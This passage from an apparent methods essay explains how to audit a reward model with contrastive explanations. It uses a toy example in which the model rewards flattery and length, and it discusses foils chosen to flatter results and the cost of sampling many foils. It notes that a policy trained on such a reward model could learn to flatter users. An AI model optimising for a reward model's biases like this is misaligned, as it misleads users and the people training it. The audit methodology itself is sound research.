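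Stating a foil is worthwhile only if it helps the reader. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Most saw an AI system's recommendation with an explanation that either gave only the reasons for the recommended exercise or compared it with another one. After 14 such tasks, participants did five more without help. The table gives average scores, adjusted for how well people did before the experiment.

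| Explanation of the recommendation | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the exercise most people would wrongly choose | 56% | 47% |
| Compared with the participant's own first answer | 57% | 43% |
| Compared with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Reasons for the recommendation only | 58% | 39% |
| No AI | 31% | 32% |

People learned more from comparisons with a likely human choice than from one-sided reasons (p = 0.02). The advantage over a random foil was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). It may also have arisen because the software presented the random exercise as something many people would choose, which was usually untrue. None of the comparisons made people more accurate while they had help, or significantly less likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

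Buçinca and colleagues measured what people learned about exercise, whereas an audit is supposed to teach readers about a model. The closest evidence on learning about a model is Yin and Neubig's experiment, in which contrastive explanations slightly improved students' guesses about GPT-2. The two experiments suggest that contrastive explanations help a little, and that the benefit may depend on using a foil the reader would have considered. This evidence is too weak to show that contrastive explanations help readers of audits make better decisions.

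Asking readers which answer they expect removes the need to guess it. But participants who had to answer before seeing the explanation felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a comparison with the predicted choice, and they learned no more.

### An audit of the toy model

These cases suggest a procedure. Suppose a developer is training a policy with the toy model and asks why the target scored 5. The auditor first has to write out the question, including its foil. Since the developer cares about what the policy will learn, a suitable version is "Why did the target score higher than the policy's other responses to this prompt?"

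The auditor then describes the foil distribution in enough detail for someone else to sample from it, including the prompts, the policy version, the sampling settings and any excluded responses. Suppose 80% of the policy's other responses are like foil A (wrong, short, flattering) and 20% are like foil B (correct, short, plain).

The auditor then samples ten foils in those proportions, eight like foil A and two like foil B, and computes Shapley values against each one. The table gives the values for each foil and two averages, one for this mixture and one for the reverse.

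| | Against foil A | Against foil B | Average, 80% A and 20% B | Average, 20% A and 80% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +2.5 | 0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Flattery | 0 | +2 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Length | +0.5 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Margin | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

With mostly foil A, correctness accounts for about three quarters of the average margin, and flattery appears minor. With mostly foil B, flattery accounts for more than the whole margin, and length counts against the target. The reward model and the target are the same in both columns. Even the same auditor could reach opposite conclusions about an unchanged reward model in audits a week apart, if the policy learned to answer correctly in between and so produced fewer responses like foil A.

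Readers cannot see this from the averages alone, so the auditor should also report the signs and the spread. In the first mixture, length helped against eight foils and hurt against two, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around an average of 0.2. Flattery made no difference against eight foils and added two points against the other two. Existing audits tend to report only part of this information. Bharadwaj and colleagues mainly measure the share of pairs in which the model prefers the edited version, which leaves out the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues use the average change in reward, which can be near zero when a feature has large effects in both directions.

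The auditor should then confirm each explanation by editing the responses. Removing the target's flattery lowers its score by two points, even though flattery made no difference against most of the foils. Shortening the target raises its score, so its length didn't help it. The positive average for length comes from its effect on wrong answers like foil A. With real text, each edit needs a second rewrite to cancel side effects. He et al. include a similar check when they look for biases. They sample 50 pairs and keep a behavior only if it passes both of their rewriting tests and the reward model disagreed with people about the pair.

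Last, the auditor limits the claim to the foils tested. A fair summary would be: "Compared with ten other responses from this version of the policy, the target won mainly because it was correct. Eight of the ten also flattered the user, so flattery could not help the target against them. Edits show that the model adds two points for flattery. Length raises the score of wrong answers and lowers that of correct ones." A developer who read only "the model rewards correctness" might start training without fixing the reward for flattery.

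The ten foils all answer one prompt and are compared with one target, so they support a claim about that target only, and so would 100 more foils for the same prompt. To support a claim about the reward model in general, the auditor has to repeat the procedure with many prompts and targets. The number of prompts matters more than the total number of pairs.

### Foils picked for their results

A developer could choose foils that make a model look good. In the toy example, flattery has a Shapley value of zero when the target is compared with foil A or foil C. Both results are accurate, and together they suggest that the model rewards correct answers. A critic could be just as selective and report only the comparison with foil B, where flattery accounts for twice the margin.

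Auditors can legitimately choose different foils for different questions, but it is misleading to choose them after seeing the results and not mention the others. One remedy is to write down the foil distribution before scoring anything, or to have someone else draw the foils. Wang and colleagues did something similar by fixing their list of 17 biases before testing it on prompts that the search had not used.

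Another remedy is to publish the result for every foil. An average can't fall outside the range of its values, so whatever the weights on foils A and B, correctness will get between 0 and 2.5 points, flattery between 0 and 2, and length between −1 and 0.5. Readers can also apply their own weights. Correctness gets more credit than flattery if foil A has more than 44% of the weight, and length gets a positive average if foil A has more than 67%. A reader who expects the policy to produce mostly correct answers can therefore see that the developer's average doesn't apply.

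Neither remedy helps if the foil distribution is one-sided, for example if all of a policy's responses flatter the user. The auditor should add at least one rewrite for each bias that would matter to the decision, even if the sampled responses don't differ in the relevant feature. A developer can still choose convenient prompts or leave an awkward feature untested, and outsiders can detect this only if they can run the reward model themselves.

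### The cost of using many foils

The opposite worry is that an audit with many foils will take too many resources, or will produce so many qualifications that nobody can act on it. Scoring rarely takes the most resources. Christian and colleagues scored up to 256,000 one-word answers for each prompt and model. In Wang and colleagues' work, the judge that decided whether each feature was undesirable used the most resources, which limited them to one family of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed 300 human judgments for each feature. Patching every component of a network is also slow.

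An auditor can therefore compute margins for many foils and use the more demanding methods only on a few that differ from one another. For example, an auditor who used one foil that resembles A and one that resembles B could learn everything in the table above except the weights, and could estimate those simply by counting how many samples resemble each.

The number of foils needed depends on how rare the important ones are. If a share q of the foils would reveal an effect, the chance of missing it in n random draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20% of foils like B, ten draws would miss all of them 11% of the time, and 14 draws would bring that below 5%. If only one foil in a hundred were plain, the auditor would need about 300 draws. A single rewrite that removes the flattery shows the same effect immediately, so testing a suspected bias this way takes much less work than drawing more samples. Wang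 and colleagues found a similar limit when they planted known biases in a reward model. Their program was most likely to propose the right feature when a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share did not.

More tests also produce more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tightened their threshold to account for the number of features they tested, and seven of their 17 candidates then failed to meet it for either the reward model or the judge. They acknowledge that an earlier filter of this kind may have been too strict, so it probably removed some real biases. An auditor who mainly worries about missing a serious flaw might accept more false alarms and check each one with new edits.

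Some audits will still end with mixed results, but these can be informative, as they were for length in the toy model. If edits don't explain why the results differ, the auditor should report the range and leave the cause open. The developer may not need to know the cause. If every edit that adds flattery raises the reward, that is reason enough to correct the model before training, even if the effect of length is still unclear.
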